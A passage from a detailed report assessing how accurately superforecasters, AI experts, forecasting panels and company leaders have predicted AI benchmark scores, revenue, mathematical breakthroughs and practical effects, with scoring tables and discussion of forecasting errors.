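In the superforecasters' defense, four questions are a small sample. They are also not independent, since three concern language models' test scores and the other concerns mathematics. Steinhardt's provisional comparison adds little, because it covered the same people's forecasts of two of the same benchmarks.

This objection weakens the claim that AI experts are better forecasters more than the claim that superforecasters underestimate AI. The tournament's superforecasters, Hypermind's paid forecasters, and Samotsvety were largely separate groups, and all of them expected much slower progress on MATH than occurred. The evidence that AI experts did better than superforecasters comes almost entirely from one tournament.

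Few AI experts took part in the tournament, and only nine of them forecast the date of "advanced AI", according to Hadshar's *What do XPT forecasts tell us about AI timelines?* (2023). Such a system would, among other things, pass a two-hour Turing test against people trying to catch it out. The experts' median was 2046, compared with 2060 for over thirty superforecasters. During the tournament, the superforecasters' median dates moved closer together, while the AI experts' moved further apart. The benchmark results show that superforecasters could agree with one another and still be wrong, so their growing agreement does not necessarily mean their dates became more accurate.

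Medians from such small groups are unstable. The institute asked for the chance that the world economy would grow by more than 15% in at least one year before 2100. The median was 25% among the five AI experts who answered in the tournament, but 5% among the 23 AI experts who answered in a survey just afterwards.

The survey also shows that people held their long-range views loosely. The 23 AI experts gave a 15% chance of such growth by 2070 when it was called "transformative AI", but only 5% by 2100. These estimates can't both be right, since anything that happens by 2070 has also happened by 2100. The superforecasters made the same mistake on a smaller scale, with 3.8% and 3%. The survey offered no reward for accuracy, which may have made people careless. Even so, AI experts who forecast a benchmark more accurately haven't necessarily thought carefully about the next 75 years.

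The experts who joined were also unusual. About 42% of them had attended a meeting of the effective altruism movement, compared with 9% of the superforecasters, according to an institute finding quoted in a comment beneath its announcement. Many people in that movement worry about advanced AI, and someone who has spent years thinking about rapid AI progress is more likely to forecast it. The tournament is therefore weak evidence about AI researchers in general, whose 2022 survey forecasts turned out badly.

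More results will come in 2030, including whether the philosopher Nick Bostrom has said by then that artificial general intelligence exists. The superforecasters gave this a 1% chance, and the five AI experts gave it 9%. It will be strong evidence for the experts' view if he has said so, but the result will barely separate the groups if he hasn't, since they gave that outcome chances of 99% and 91%.

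### Forecasts from before ChatGPT

Participants in the tournament stopped updating their forecasts on 31 October 2022, a month before OpenAI released ChatGPT. That timing explains some of their pessimism about language models, but not why superforecasters did worse than AI experts, since both groups had the same deadline.

Being unable to update their forecasts for two or three years may have hurt superforecasters more than domain experts, because people who updated often were more accurate in the Good Judgment Project. But anyone who uses a timeline to plan needs a forecast that is accurate years in advance.

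Some of the AI experts' advantage may have come from following AI news. In the first stage, the superforecasters gave only a 5% chance that the MATH record would be above 55% in 2024. Minerva reached 50% at about the time they were answering, and many of them had probably not heard of it. Steinhardt thinks the experts may have done better just because they knew about Minerva. Superforecasters could learn about such results with a few hours of reading.

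By a later stage, at least one participant was citing Steinhardt's contest as a warning against underestimating progress. The superforecasters raised their forecasts for MATH, but Steinhardt still judged the new ones too low.

A newer study also counts against the idea that people underestimated AI only because ChatGPT had not come out yet. *Forecasting LLM-enabled biorisk and the efficacy of safeguards* (Williams, Righetti and colleagues, 2025) surveyed 46 experts in biology and biosecurity and 22 leading generalist forecasters. Most participants expected AI to take until after 2030 to outperform the best of five teams of virologists on a test of troubleshooting virology experiments. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting biosecurity risks from large language models and the efficacy of safeguards* reports that OpenAI's o3 model had matched a group of top virologists by April 2025,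 within months of the survey and before the study came out.

According to *AIs are expert level at many virology skills*, o3 scored 43.8% on the test, while virologists with internet access averaged 22.1% on questions in their own specialities.

In this case, both the experts and the superforecasters were wrong. The experts knew biology, but probably few of them followed AI as closely as the AI experts in the tournament. Knowing how hard a test is for people does not seem to help much in predicting when AI will pass it.

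Sarma and colleagues recommend frequent tournaments on AI milestones six to 24 months away, with separate records for machine-learning researchers, superforecasters and prediction markets. The results would show whether superforecasters catch up with AI experts once they can update their forecasts, much sooner than the questions for 2030 would.

### Test scores and practical effects

The most interesting defence of superforecasters is that their forecasts shouldn't be scored on benchmarks, because a forecaster who doubts the hype might be wrong about a model's test scores but still correctly predict its effects in the world.

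A trial of laboratory work gives this some support. The nonprofit Active Site gave 153 novices eight weeks to complete tasks involved in reconstructing a virus. Some could use only the internet, and others could also use the language models of mid-2025. Parry, Williams and colleagues, in *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*, asked 30 superforecasters, 30 biosecurity experts and 17 virologists to predict how many novices would complete all three core tasks. The medians for the superforecasters and the virologists were:

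| | Internet only | Internet and language models |
|---|---|---|
| Superforecasters' forecast | 8% | 16% |
| Virologists' forecast | 30% | 40% |
| Actual result | 6.6% | 5.2% |

The superforecasters were closest in both columns, followed by the biosecurity experts and then the virologists. All three groups overestimated how well the novices with AI would do. Models that could match top virologists on a written test gave beginners no measurable help with the practical work.

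The trial is much weaker evidence that superforecasters are better at predicting AI's effects. The difference between their forecasts and the experts' was not statistically significant, though the order of the three groups stayed the same in over three-quarters of the researchers' simulated resamples. The virologists' main mistake was to greatly overestimate how many novices would succeed without AI. Comparing the two columns shows that the superforecasters expected AI to add 8 percentage points and the virologists expected it to add 10, so the two groups were almost equally wrong about the effect of AI itself.

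AI experts did not take part as a group, so we can't tell from the trial how they would have compared with superforecasters. General scepticism about technology would have made a forecaster more accurate in this trial and on climate, but less accurate on all four of the tournament's AI results.

After learning the result, most participants lowered their forecasts for future trials. Their median prediction is that 7% of novices with language models would succeed in a repeat of the trial in 2026, and 11% in 2030. A repeat would show whether they had lowered their forecasts too much.

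## Do panels that follow AI closely forecast it better?

People who follow AI closely have forecast it more accurately than the researchers in one-off surveys, but they have also mostly underestimated its progress. Enthusiasts in one survey were almost right about several benchmarks in 2025. The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP), whose members are more eminent, forecast too low on most of the questions about AI's abilities that now have answers. Superforecasters lagged behind experts in the 2022 tournament, but those on LEAP do not.

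### The Metaculus record up to 2023

In 2019 the grant-maker Open Philanthropy commissioned 111 questions about AI progress on Metaculus, with prize money for accuracy. By June 2023, 69 of them had clear answers. Prieto (2023) found in *Takeaways from the Metaculus AI Progress Tournament* that the crowd had underestimated progress on benchmarks and overestimated growth in computing power and in the number of research papers. These errors cancelled out across the 69 questions, so the forecasts showed no overall bias.

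The overestimates may have little to do with AI. Some of the computing questions concerned a list of supercomputers that mostly run scientific simulations, and the number of new papers in a six-month period may depend on conference deadlines. The benchmark questions are closer to what a planner wants to know.

The crowd was not very accurate either. About 70% of its forecasts beat a flat guess that spreads probability evenly over the whole range. It averaged 0.70 on Metaculus's version of the logarithmic score, where higher is better and a flat guess gets zero, compared with 2.17 for all the site's numerical questions. When the crowd was too optimistic, it was usually far too optimistic. Outcomes fell below its 10th percentile more often than between its 10th and 50th, whereas with good calibration four times as many would fall in the second range as in the first.

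A mix of top Metaculus forecasters and AI safety experts answered a slightly earlier set of questions and averaged 1.77. That score is much better, but it covers only 11 numerical questions, which may have been easier.

### 421 forecasts of one year

Around the end of 2024, the website AI Digest invited people to forecast what AI would do in 2025, and 421 took part. Epoch AI, a research group that measures AI progress, analysed the results with AI Digest and the AI Futures Project.

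Most of the 421 respondents came through AI Digest's newsletter and its posts on X. Nearly three-quarters reported some professional or academic experience in AI, usually five years or less. Half expected machines to do every task better and more cheaply than people by 2030, whereas the researchers surveyed in 2023 gave a 50% chance of this happening by 2047. Three-quarters saw more than a 10% chance that such machines would lead to something extremely bad, such as human extinction. These views come from a particular community, so the survey is a useful test of how well that community forecasts.

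The survey covered five benchmarks:

| Benchmark | Score when the survey opened | Median forecast for end of 2025 | Actual |
|---|---|---|---|
| RE-Bench (machine-learning research problems) | 0.60 | 1.1 | 1.13 |
| SWE-bench Verified (fixing real software faults) | 55% | 88% | 80.9% |
| Cybench (cybersecurity contests) | 35% | 62% | 82% |
| OSWorld (simple computer tasks) | 24.5% | 60% | 72.6% |
| FrontierMath (very hard mathematics) | 2% | 40% | 40.7% |

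A score of 1 on RE-Bench is the human expert level, so the forecasters correctly expected AI to pass human experts on it within the year. Their forecasts were far too low only on Cybench, and somewhat too high on SWE-bench Verified.

The FrontierMath forecast was partly lucky. OpenAI announced its o3 model while the survey was open, and the best score rose from 2% to about 24%. The median forecast was about 30% too low among people who answered before the announcement and about 10% too high among those who answered afterwards. The combined forecast almost exactly matched the result.

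Some of the outcomes are also less certain than they appear in the table. The RE-Bench score comes from one model on five of the seven problems, and two strong rivals were never tested on it. OSWorld's maintainers changed most of its tasks in July 2025, so the scores at the start and end of the year are not strictly comparable.

Between a quarter and two-fifths of those who answered each question also gave a range they were 80% sure would contain the result. On the five benchmarks, an average of 81% of these ranges did, so these forecasters were far better calibrated than software estimators. But everyone was forecasting the same five results, so one surprising model release could have changed that figure substantially.

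### Revenue, risk and public concern

The same people were less accurate about AI's effects. They expected OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI to have a combined annualised revenue (the latest month's revenue multiplied by 12) of $16 billion by the end of 2025. It was $30.4 billion, and only 58% of the forecasters' 80% confidence ranges included that figure. They also expected 2% of Americans to name computers or advancing technology as the country's most important problem, but about 0.6% did.

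Respondents also forecast whether OpenAI would raise its own ratings of how dangerous its models were. The median respondent gave a 60% chance of a higher rating for cybersecurity, 65% for the ability to act autonomously, and 30% for help with chemical, biological and nuclear weapons. OpenAI raised all three. The average Brier score for these forecasts is 0.26, slightly worse than the 0.25 for answering 50% every time. Three questions about one company are too few to judge the forecasters by, but there is no sign that following AI closely helped here.

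Respondents with short timelines did not do better on the benchmark questions. Those who expected machines to surpass people at every task by 2030 averaged −0.01, and those who expected it later averaged 0.06, where higher is better. The difference is small and could easily be due to chance.

The comparison covers a narrow range of views, because nine in ten of the 421 expected such machines by 2040. It mostly compares people who say 2028 with people who say 2035, and includes few who say 2070. It also can't settle disputes about how well benchmark scores predict human-level AI. Epoch AI notes that Eli Lifland and Ege Erdil differ by many years on when human-level AI will arrive, largely because Erdil thinks benchmark scores are a poorer guide to it than Lifland does, so the two could make identical forecasts for FrontierMath.

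### The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel

LEAP began in June 2025 and surveys people a government would be likely to consult. Its 339 experts at launch included 76 computer scientists, 76 people from the AI industry, 68 economists and 119 specialists in AI policy. According to the Forecasting Research Institute, 20 of the industry members worked for one of five leading AI companies. About 60 superforecasters and 1,400 members of the public answer the same questions.

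Each monthly survey has five or six questions. Murphy and colleagues report that the median expert spent 44 minutes on a survey, the median superforecaster 90 and the median member of the public 29. Experts earn about $167 per survey and superforecasters half that, with prizes for accuracy and well-argued reasons.

Most of the questions are about 2027 or later, but several of those have in effect already been answered. The forecasts in the table below are the experts' medians unless marked otherwise.

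| Question | Forecast | Outcome so far |
|---|---|---|
| FrontierMath, end of 2025 | 31% | 41% |
| FrontierMath, end of 2027 | 55% | 94% by September 2026 |
| FrontierMath, end of 2030 | 75% | 94% by September 2026 |
| LiveCodeBench Pro (hard programming problems), 2026 | 14% | At least 33% |
| LiveCodeBench Pro, end of 2030 | 33% | At least 33% |
| Time horizon at 80% success, end of 2026 | 3.4 hours | 3.1 hours by May 2026 |
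| OpenAI and Anthropic's annualised revenue, end of 2026 | $90 billion (superforecasters) | $100 billion by July 2026 |
| AI solves, or substantially helps to solve, a Millennium Prize problem by 2027 | 10% chance | Solved in September 2026 |

On FrontierMath, LEAP's experts forecast less accurately than AI Digest's respondents, even though they answered about six months later and had less of the year left to predict. One reason is that the two groups saw different starting scores. AI Digest eventually showed its respondents OpenAI's own score of about 24%, while LEAP showed Epoch AI's more careful measurement of 19%.

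The 2025 score of 40.7% was within the experts' typical range, as the median expert put the chance of a score above 41.3% at one in four. The experts did worse on later dates. For 2030, the median expert gave a one-in-four chance of a score above 93%, but AI reached 94% more than four years before that deadline.

The panel answered the programming question between 20 November and 20 December 2025. Soon afterwards, OpenAI's GPT-5.2 scored 33%, the level the median expert expected at the end of 2030, according to the Forecasting Research Institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research and Development*. A comment beneath that article notes that the test had only 15 problems, so 33% means five correct answers. The margin of error on that score runs from about 15% to 58%. The question uses the best score by any model, so a lucky run would count. However, Todd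 puts the best score at 53% by the end of 2025, which makes luck a less convincing explanation.

The time-horizon question stays open until the end of December. When the survey began on 20 April 2026, the best model managed tasks of 1.5 hours at 80% success. The median expert forecast 3.4 hours, which implies a doubling about every seven months. On 8 May, three days before the survey closed, METR published a figure of 3 hours and 6 minutes for a preview of Anthropic's Mythos model. The Forecasting Research Institute says this was already within the range of the experts' and superforecasters' medians, with more than seven months to go. Todd, a panel member, had forecast 6 hours and judged in October that this was on track.

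### The Millennium Prize problem

The panel expected AI to help solve a Millennium Prize problem much sooner than ordinary AI researchers did, but its forecasts were still much too cautious. LEAP's *Wave 2* (2025) reports that in August and September 2025 the median expert gave AI a 10% chance of solving one, or substantially assisting in solving one, by 2027, 20% by 2030 and 60% by 2040. Linear interpolation between the last two figures gives a 50% chance by about 2037. The researchers in the December 2024 survey had said about 2054, but their question required AI to work without further human input.

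AI solved the Navier–Stokes problem about a year after the panel answered. Superforecasters and the public had given about the same probabilities as the experts, so the result doesn't show which group forecasts better.

The question separates individual experts. A quarter of them put the chance by 2027 at 3% or less, and a tenth put it at 44.5% or more. Someone who said 44.5% gave the event about 15 times the probability of someone who said 3%, which is a lot of evidence from one question. Relying on that question alone would be unwise, because anyone who is enthusiastic about everything would also have said 44.5%. But LEAP asks the same people dozens of questions, and their combined scores should distinguish well-informed experts from merely enthusiastic ones.

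Many panellists with high forecasts cited a January 2025 statement by the head of Google DeepMind, who said that the company and a team of mathematicians were close to solving one of the problems, perhaps within a year and a half. Those with low forecasts mostly ignored this or dismissed it as corporate talk. One of them cited the president of the Clay Mathematics Institute, which offers the prizes, who had said in June 2025 that AI was very far from contributing anything serious. The solution came from OpenAI, 20 months after the DeepMind statement. That statement was slightly early and did not mention a rival, but it was a far better guide than the Clay president's.

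Many of the low forecasters also reasoned from history. People had solved one of the seven problems in the 25 years since the institute announced the prizes. At that rate, the chance of at least one more solution would be about 9% by the end of 2027, 19% by the end of 2030 and 46% by the end of 2040. The panel's first two medians, 10% and 20%, are almost the same as the first two of these figures. The typical expert's forecast for the next five years was therefore roughly what it would have been if AI took part in any solution but didn't change the pace.

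Some low answers may reflect the time needed to award a prize rather than doubts about AI's ability. The institute's rules require at least two years between the publication of a solution and the award, and many panellists thought this put 2027 and 2030 almost out of reach. Metaculus' *When will AI solve a Millennium Problem* (2024) also depends on more than ability. Its 17 forecasters gave a median of December 2035 for a proof that AI produces independently and a peer-reviewed journal publishes. All of these dates were years too late for a planner who needs to know when AI can do the mathematics.

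### Superforecasters catch up

Todd concludes that superforecasters and the general public underestimated AI progress most over the past 18 months, and that AI experts did better but still expected slower progress than occurred. LEAP's median forecasts only partly support this. On FrontierMath, experts and superforecasters gave similar forecasts, and the public's was lower, at 27% for the end of 2025. Where experts and superforecasters disagreed in the early surveys, the experts usually expected more progress.

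On some questions, though, superforecasters expected faster progress than the experts did. They expected AI-discovered drugs to make up 45% of sales of newly approved American drugs in 2040, while the experts expected 25%. In spring 2026, they expected AI to manage eight-hour software tasks two years sooner than the experts did. They also gave the earliest median forecast of any group, 2028, for when AI would beat superforecasters on ForecastBench, a benchmark of forecasting skill.

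Good Judgment's *What Superforecasters Actually Said About ForecastBench* (2026) objects to calling superforecasters "bullish" on that basis, and says that the full report is more nuanced than the summary. Good Judgment sells superforecasters' services, so it has an interest in the matter. De Neufville's *Tetlock Among the Machines* (2026) reports a July 2026 announcement by the Forecasting Research Institute that AI agents were probably level with skilled human forecasters on the benchmark. The 2028 forecast could still turn out to be right, since being level falls short of winning, but it no longer looks aggressive.

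The superforecasters have also changed their minds more than the experts. LEAP twice asked its members to rate AI's likely impact by 2040 on a scale of technological importance, where 8 is comparable to electricity and 10 to the rise of humans. Over nine months, the experts' average rose from 7.86 to 8.06 and the superforecasters' from 7.50 to 7.89, which roughly halved the gap. On this panel, which surveys its members repeatedly, unlike the 2022 tournament, the superforecasters seem to have learned most of what the experts knew.

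Knowledge of AI made surprisingly little difference to the experts' forecasts. The Forecasting Research Institute compared its four types of expert on every suitable question, and only 32 of 408 comparisons showed a statistically significant difference, when chance alone would produce about 20. Computer scientists and economists made similar forecasts, so a planner can't improve on the panel's median by listening only to the computer scientists.

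### Why the forecasts were too low

The simplest cause of the miss is an out-of-date starting point. AI Digest's survey put the three companies' combined revenue at $4.7 billion, using an OpenAI figure from August 2024. By the end of that year, OpenAI and Anthropic alone were at about $6.4 billion. Many respondents assumed that revenue would double or triple in a year. Tripling gives $14.1 billion from the survey's figure and $19.2 billion from the later one. The old figure therefore explains part of the miss, and the rest comes from revenue growing nearly fivefold, which is faster than those respondents assumed.

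A wrong starting figure can also hide an error in the opposite direction. In 2025 LEAP told its panellists that generative AI assisted with 2% of American work hours, and the median expert forecast 4% by the end of the year. The outcome was higher, at 5.7%, but economists later revised the starting figure to about 4.1%. On the revised figures, use grew by only about 40%, while the experts had expected it to double. Doubling the revised starting figure would have given a forecast of about 8%, which is too high.

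Todd blames many of his own misses on a different mistake, which was that he often forecast halfway between an old trend and a new one. AI progress had sped up in 2024, and in early 2025 nobody could tell whether the faster pace would last. If an ability doubles every eight months on the old trend and every four months on the new one, after 16 months it will have grown 4-fold or 16-fold. A forecast in the middle, 8-fold, will be half the true figure if the new trend continues and twice the true figure if progress returns to the old one.

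This was a reasonable way to hedge, and calling it a mistake relies partly on hindsight. But with this approach, one wrong guess about the trend makes a forecaster's predictions for mathematics, programming and revenue all too low.

Todd also admits that he treated equal gains in percentage points as equal amounts of progress. When a test is still very hard for AI, a rise from 2% to 4% can take as much progress as one from 10% to 20%, because each doubles the number of problems solved. Forecasters who expect scores to rise by the same number of percentage points every month will then forecast scores that are too low.

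FrontierMath gives this idea mixed support. The best score rose from about 1% in June 2024 to 19% in April 2025. Extending that rise in a straight line gives 34% for the end of 2025 and 50% for September 2026. The usual alternative is an S-shaped curve, on which the odds of solving a problem, score ÷ (100% − score), grow by the same factor every month. That gives 77% and 98%. The actual scores were 41% and 94%, so the straight line was closer for the end of 2025 but 44 percentage points too low for September 2026. One of Epoch AI's own staff wrote in May 2025 that the score would clearly pass 50% by the end of the year, but it reached only 41%.

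The last cause is judging by how hard a test looks. Many of the AI Digest respondents who explained their Cybench forecasts cited the test's apparent difficulty instead of extrapolating from past scores. In LEAP, one mathematician doubted that language models would ever excel at complex mathematics, arguing that they only reproduce patterns in language. Todd gave a 7% chance of a Millennium Prize solution by the end of 2027, partly from a belief that solving hard problems with known answers was much easier for AI than having new ideas. These arguments are serious, and some may prove right about other abilities, but a forecaster who relies on them still has to guess how many years a "very hard" task will take.

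Some respondents also wrongly assumed that fear of scrutiny would keep AI developers from publishing high scores on a hacking test or raising their own danger ratings.

### When experts expected too much

Forecasters made the opposite error in METR's 2025 trial of AI coding tools. Sixteen experienced developers worked on 246 tasks in software projects they knew well, and METR randomly decided whether they could use AI on each one. Before the trial, the developers expected AI to cut the time by 24%. Outside experts in machine learning predicted a 38% cut, and outside economists predicted 39%. Tasks took 19% longer with AI. Even afterwards, the developers believed AI had cut the time by about 20%.

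The experts' predictions here were further from the truth than the developers', and both groups were wrong about the direction. The estimate is imprecise, with a 95% range from 2% to 39% longer, but the whole range is far from what either group of experts predicted.

METR's follow-up, reported in February 2026, no longer found a slowdown. Developers returning from the first trial took an estimated 18% less time with AI, and new recruits 4% less, though both estimates were consistent with no effect. METR thinks these figures probably understate the time saved, because many developers left out tasks they were unwilling to do without AI. So the experts who expected a large saving in early 2025 may have been wrong partly because they expected it too soon.

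The Metaculus record, the coding trial and the forecast of public concern all fit a pattern in which forecasters underestimate test scores and overestimate practical effects. Revenue is an exception. The people in AI Digest's survey were more optimistic about AI than almost anyone, yet they predicted only about half of what customers would pay for it. The pattern is therefore not a reliable basis for adjusting forecasts.

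## How accurate have named forecasters and company leaders been?

Of the individuals who have made public predictions about AI, Daniel Kokotajlo has one of the best records, though he has got a good deal wrong. Leaders of AI companies have mostly been too early. Few of these people's predictions can be scored cleanly, because public figures seldom give probabilities or spell out what would count as success. The deadlines for these eight have all passed:

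| Forecaster | Prediction | Deadline | Outcome | Does the verdict depend on interpretation? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kokotajlo, 2021 | The largest training run uses about 5 × 10²⁵ operations | 2024 | At least 3 × 10²⁵ | A little |
| AI 2027, April 2025 | The leading company's annualised revenue reaches $18 billion | End of 2025 | About $20 billion | No |
| AI 2027, April 2025 | AI scores 85% on SWE-bench Verified | Mid-2025 | 74.5% | No |
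| Dario Amodei, March 2025 | AI writes 90% of code | September 2025 | Perhaps at Anthropic, not elsewhere | Heavily |
| Sam Altman, January 2025 | AI agents "may" join the workforce and change companies' output | End of 2025 | Mainly in software | Heavily |
| Elon Musk, 2024 | AI is "probably" smarter than any single human | End of 2025 | Not across the board | Somewhat |
| Gary Marcus, 2025 | No system can do more than four tasks on an agreed list | End of 2025 | Correct | No |
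| Eric Schmidt, July 2025 | World-class AI mathematicians are likely | July 2026 | About on time | Yes |

### "What 2026 Looks Like"

In 2021, a year before ChatGPT, Kokotajlo published a story about how AI might develop in each year from 2022 to 2026. He offered it as the most realistic single path he could describe, not as a list of forecasts. *Evaluating “What 2026 Looks Like” So Far* (2025), by an outside reader, picked out 35 statements about the first three years and graded them:

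| Year | Right | Partly right or ambiguous | Wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2022 | 7 | 1 | 1 |
| 2023 | 5 | 4 | 1 |
| 2024 | 7 | 4 | 5 |
| Total | 19 | 9 | 7 |

(The grader's own totals for the last two columns are each one too low.) The share of correct predictions fell from 78% in the first year to 44% in the third. Kokotajlo did better on technical details than on society. He foresaw roughly how much computing power the largest training run would use, but he wrongly expected the hype to fade in 2024 and the growth in chatbot users to slow. The grader thought Kokotajlo had slightly underestimated AI's abilities.

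One person graded the statements in about an hour, mostly by intuition, and some of them, such as "The hype is building", are easy to mark as right. The grader also rated each statement's difficulty from 1 (already widely known) to 5 (prescient, with no trend to go on). Every statement marked wrong had a difficulty of at least 3, so Kokotajlo's clear errors were all in claims that went beyond what experts already agreed on.

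### The pace of AI 2027

*AI 2027*, which Kokotajlo wrote with Eli Lifland and others, appeared in April 2025. In its scenario, AI takes over all coding at a leading company early in 2027 and becomes superintelligent by the end of that year. Lifland said on the AXRP podcast (*Eli Lifland on AI 2027*, 2026) that they wanted the story to be as plausible as its level of detail allowed, knowing that each added detail made the whole less likely. The timeline was close to Kokotajlo's median when they began writing, but by publication the team's rough median for an AI that could do all of a top engineer's coding was 2028, so it is a little unfair to treat 2027 as their forecast.

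In Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026), in *Grading AI 2027’s 2025 Predictions*, the authors checked the scenario's numbers and asked how fast reality was moving by comparison. For a forecast of when something will happen, one can write

pace = predicted wait ÷ actual wait

In the scenario, leading AI companies reach valuations of $500 billion in June 2025, two months after publication. OpenAI was worth $300 billion at publication and reached $500 billion six months later, in October. On this measure, actual progress was therefore about a third as fast as in the scenario.

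Lifland and Kokotajlo estimated that progress was about 65% as fast as in the scenario. The clearest miss was SWE-bench Verified, where the scenario had the best score rising by 13 percentage points and it rose by 2.5. Revenue grew slightly faster than in the scenario, and the gap had widened by September 2026. According to Todd, the scenario had the largest AI company earning $38 billion a year by then, while Anthropic was earning around $65 billion.

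The 65% figure is an average across categories. Averaging the individual predictions instead gives 75%, and their median is 84%. The authors preferred the lower figure because seven of the 15 predictions were about computing power, which they consider less central. The pace for time horizons is either 104% or 66%, because the curve they originally published contained an error and did not match their model. The authors were grading their own predictions and could have used these choices to flatter the result, but for the headline figure they chose the method that gave the lowest score.

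The authors have since raised their estimate, to about 75% in July 2026 and then to 70–90% in August, when Lifland and colleagues graded the scenario again. The difference matters to a planner because it shifts the dates of the scenario's takeoff, the period from full automation of coding to superintelligence. In the scenario, takeoff begins about 21 months after publication and ends about 33 months after. At a constant 65% of that pace, it would run from December 2027 to mid-2029, and at 90%, from March 2027 to spring 2028.

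In November, Lifland and colleagues estimated that AI was speeding up its own development five months ahead of the scenario's schedule. They based this on METR's estimate that Anthropic was progressing at about twice the historical rate, though METR would not have been surprised by anything from 1.3 to 3 times.

The technology writer Ramez Naam reached nearly the opposite conclusion in the same month. *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) compared the scenario with data from OpenAI and Google on the work their own staff give to AI. At an 80% success rate, AI in the scenario could handle tasks more than 100 times as long as those it could handle inside either company. The scenario's authors based their time-horizon grade on METR's test tasks, while Naam used messier real work, so AI could be close to the scenario's pace on tests and far behind it at work. Naam's measure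 seems closer to what automating a company's research would require, but it is harder to compare with a scenario written in terms of test tasks.

The authors have moved their dates both earlier and later. In February 2026 Kokotajlo's median for full automation of coding was 2029, and by August it was November 2027. Anyone scoring him on that milestone will have to decide which of these forecasts to use.

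### Ninety per cent of the code

In March 2025 Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, told the Council on Foreign Relations that AI would be writing 90% of code in three to six months and might be writing "essentially all of the code" in a year. Fortune (2025) reported this as a prediction about all the code produced, and said the change could eliminate thousands of jobs.

On that reading he was wrong. According to Fortune (2026), AI was writing about 20–40% of the code at most businesses in January 2026, four months after the first deadline. The Information asked Anthropic's own chatbot to grade the prediction. It gave an F and estimated that AI had written 20–25% of the code that companies put into use.

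If he meant Anthropic, he was roughly right, though the company's figures are hard to reconcile. MIT Sloan Management Review Middle East's *Anthropic Says AI Now Writes 90% of Its Code* reports the 90% he predicted. But Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* says Claude had written "more than 80%" of the code added to the company's codebase as of May 2026. *Top engineers at Anthropic, OpenAI say AI now writes 100% of their code* (Nolan, 2026) reports that a senior Anthropic engineer said AI writes all of his code. The answer may depend on whether one counts all the code AI writes, the code that staff accept, or one engineer's code.

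The share of code written by AI is also a poor measure of how much work AI saves. In *Is 90% of code at Anthropic being written by AIs?*, Redwood Research guesses that engineers would be less than twice as productive with AI writing 90% of the code, because AI makes it easy to produce a lot of very low-value code. Amodei later said that a company at 90% usually needs just as many engineers, and perhaps more. So the interpretation that makes his forecast correct is of little use to a ministry worried about jobs.

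Amodei's prediction has also become easier to defend as people repeat it. By January 2026, Fortune was describing it as "up to 90%" within six to nine months, which, perhaps unintentionally, gives him three more months and makes 90% a maximum.

A month later, Amodei told Patel that AI progress in general, not code specifically, had gone about as he expected, with "plus or minus a year or two here and there". That margin is reasonable for a forecast ten years ahead, but it would rule out almost nothing for a forecast three to six months ahead.

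### Altman and Musk

In January 2025 Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, wrote that during the year "we may see the first AI agents join the workforce" and materially change companies' output (quoted in full in Intelligibberish's *AI Prediction Scorecard*, 2026). Agents did join the workforce in the sense that companies began to use them, but at most some programming teams saw their output change materially. Lifland and Kokotajlo judge that general-purpose agents struggled to gain wide use that year, as they had predicted in their scenario, while Anthropic's coding agent was bringing in more than $500 million a year by September.

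The larger problem is that Altman said "may" without giving a probability, so no scoring rule applies. The outcome barely counts against him if he thought the chance was 30%, but counts heavily if he thought it was 90%.

In 2024 Musk predicted that AI would "probably be smarter than any single human next year". The blogger jessicata, who grades AI predictions every year, called this mostly false, but noted that AI's uneven abilities make it hard to judge. In 2025 Musk said that superintelligence might arrive that year and, if not, would arrive "next year for sure", which means by the end of 2026. Someone who predicts "next year" every year will eventually be right, so a planner can learn nothing about timing from that success.

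### What the sceptics said

Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist and prominent critic of the AI industry, made a much more precise prediction. He and Miles Brundage, a former OpenAI policy researcher, had agreed on a list of hard tasks, such as reliably writing more than 10,000 lines of bug-free code from a plain description. Marcus predicted that no single system would be able to do more than four of them by the end of 2025. jessicata thought AI could perhaps do one of the tasks, and a commenter thought it could probably do the coding task too, but Marcus would be right in either case.

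Marcus did worse on mathematics. In July 2025 Eric Schmidt, the former head of Google, predicted that world-class AI mathematicians were likely within a year, and Marcus called the forecast "pure fantasy", according to Todd. A year later, the forecaster Ajeya Cotra wrote on the blog Planned Obsolescence (2026) about AI proving dozens of esoteric theorems, and the Navier–Stokes result followed in September. Schmidt was far closer than Marcus, although it is debatable whether a system that proves theorems is a "mathematician".

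These two results fit the distinction Williams (2026) draws in *The Crazy AI People Are Directionally Correct* between the direction of change in AI and its speed and scale. Marcus was right that AI would not do certain things within months, but that is a safer claim than saying it cannot do them, because a striking event usually doesn't happen in any given year. A sceptic who said "no" to 20 bold predictions, two of which came true, would be right 90% of the time but would have missed both events that a planner needed to know about.

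### Todd's comparison

Todd concluded in October 2026 that almost everyone had underestimated AI over the previous 18 months except company leaders, who were slightly too optimistic. As a rule of thumb, he suggests expecting something to take six to 18 months when a leader says it will happen in six.

The two sides of this comparison come from different kinds of evidence. For experts, superforecasters and the public, Todd mainly uses questions from LEAP, where the organisers chose the questions in advance and recorded everyone's answers. Company leaders make predictions in speeches and interviews, with no fixed list, so the result depends on which remarks someone chooses to count. Schmidt's forecast about mathematics is well known now partly because it came true. Todd also has a stake in the answer. Critics had accused his March 2025 article on AGI of believing company hype, and he now argues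 that it was too cautious. (He does report his own bad misses.)

jessicata graded eleven predictions about 2025 and found one correct, one partly correct and nine wrong or probably wrong. Eight of the nine overestimated what AI would do. As jessicata points out, people who expect striking progress are more likely to make striking short-range predictions. This list and Todd's panel questions can therefore both be accurate records, even though they show errors in opposite directions.

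The rule of thumb does fairly well on Amodei's prediction if the prediction is taken to cover only Anthropic. The rule stretches his six months to between six and 18, which gives September 2025 to September 2026, and the company reported more than 80% in May. For code in general the rule probably fails, since most businesses were still far below 90% in January 2026. It also becomes vague for longer forecasts. In 2025 Altman said that AGI would probably arrive during the current US presidential term, which lasts four years from January 2025. Multiplying that wait by one to three gives a date between 2029 and 2037. Todd proposes the rule only for short waits and derived it from a period of unusually fast progress. It needs testing on predictions that are still open.

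### Luck among many forecasters

Thousands of people make public predictions about AI, and some will build up good records by chance. Suppose 1,000 people guess the answers to ten yes-or-no questions by tossing a coin. The expected number who get all ten right is

1,000 × (1 ÷ 2)¹⁰ ≈ 1

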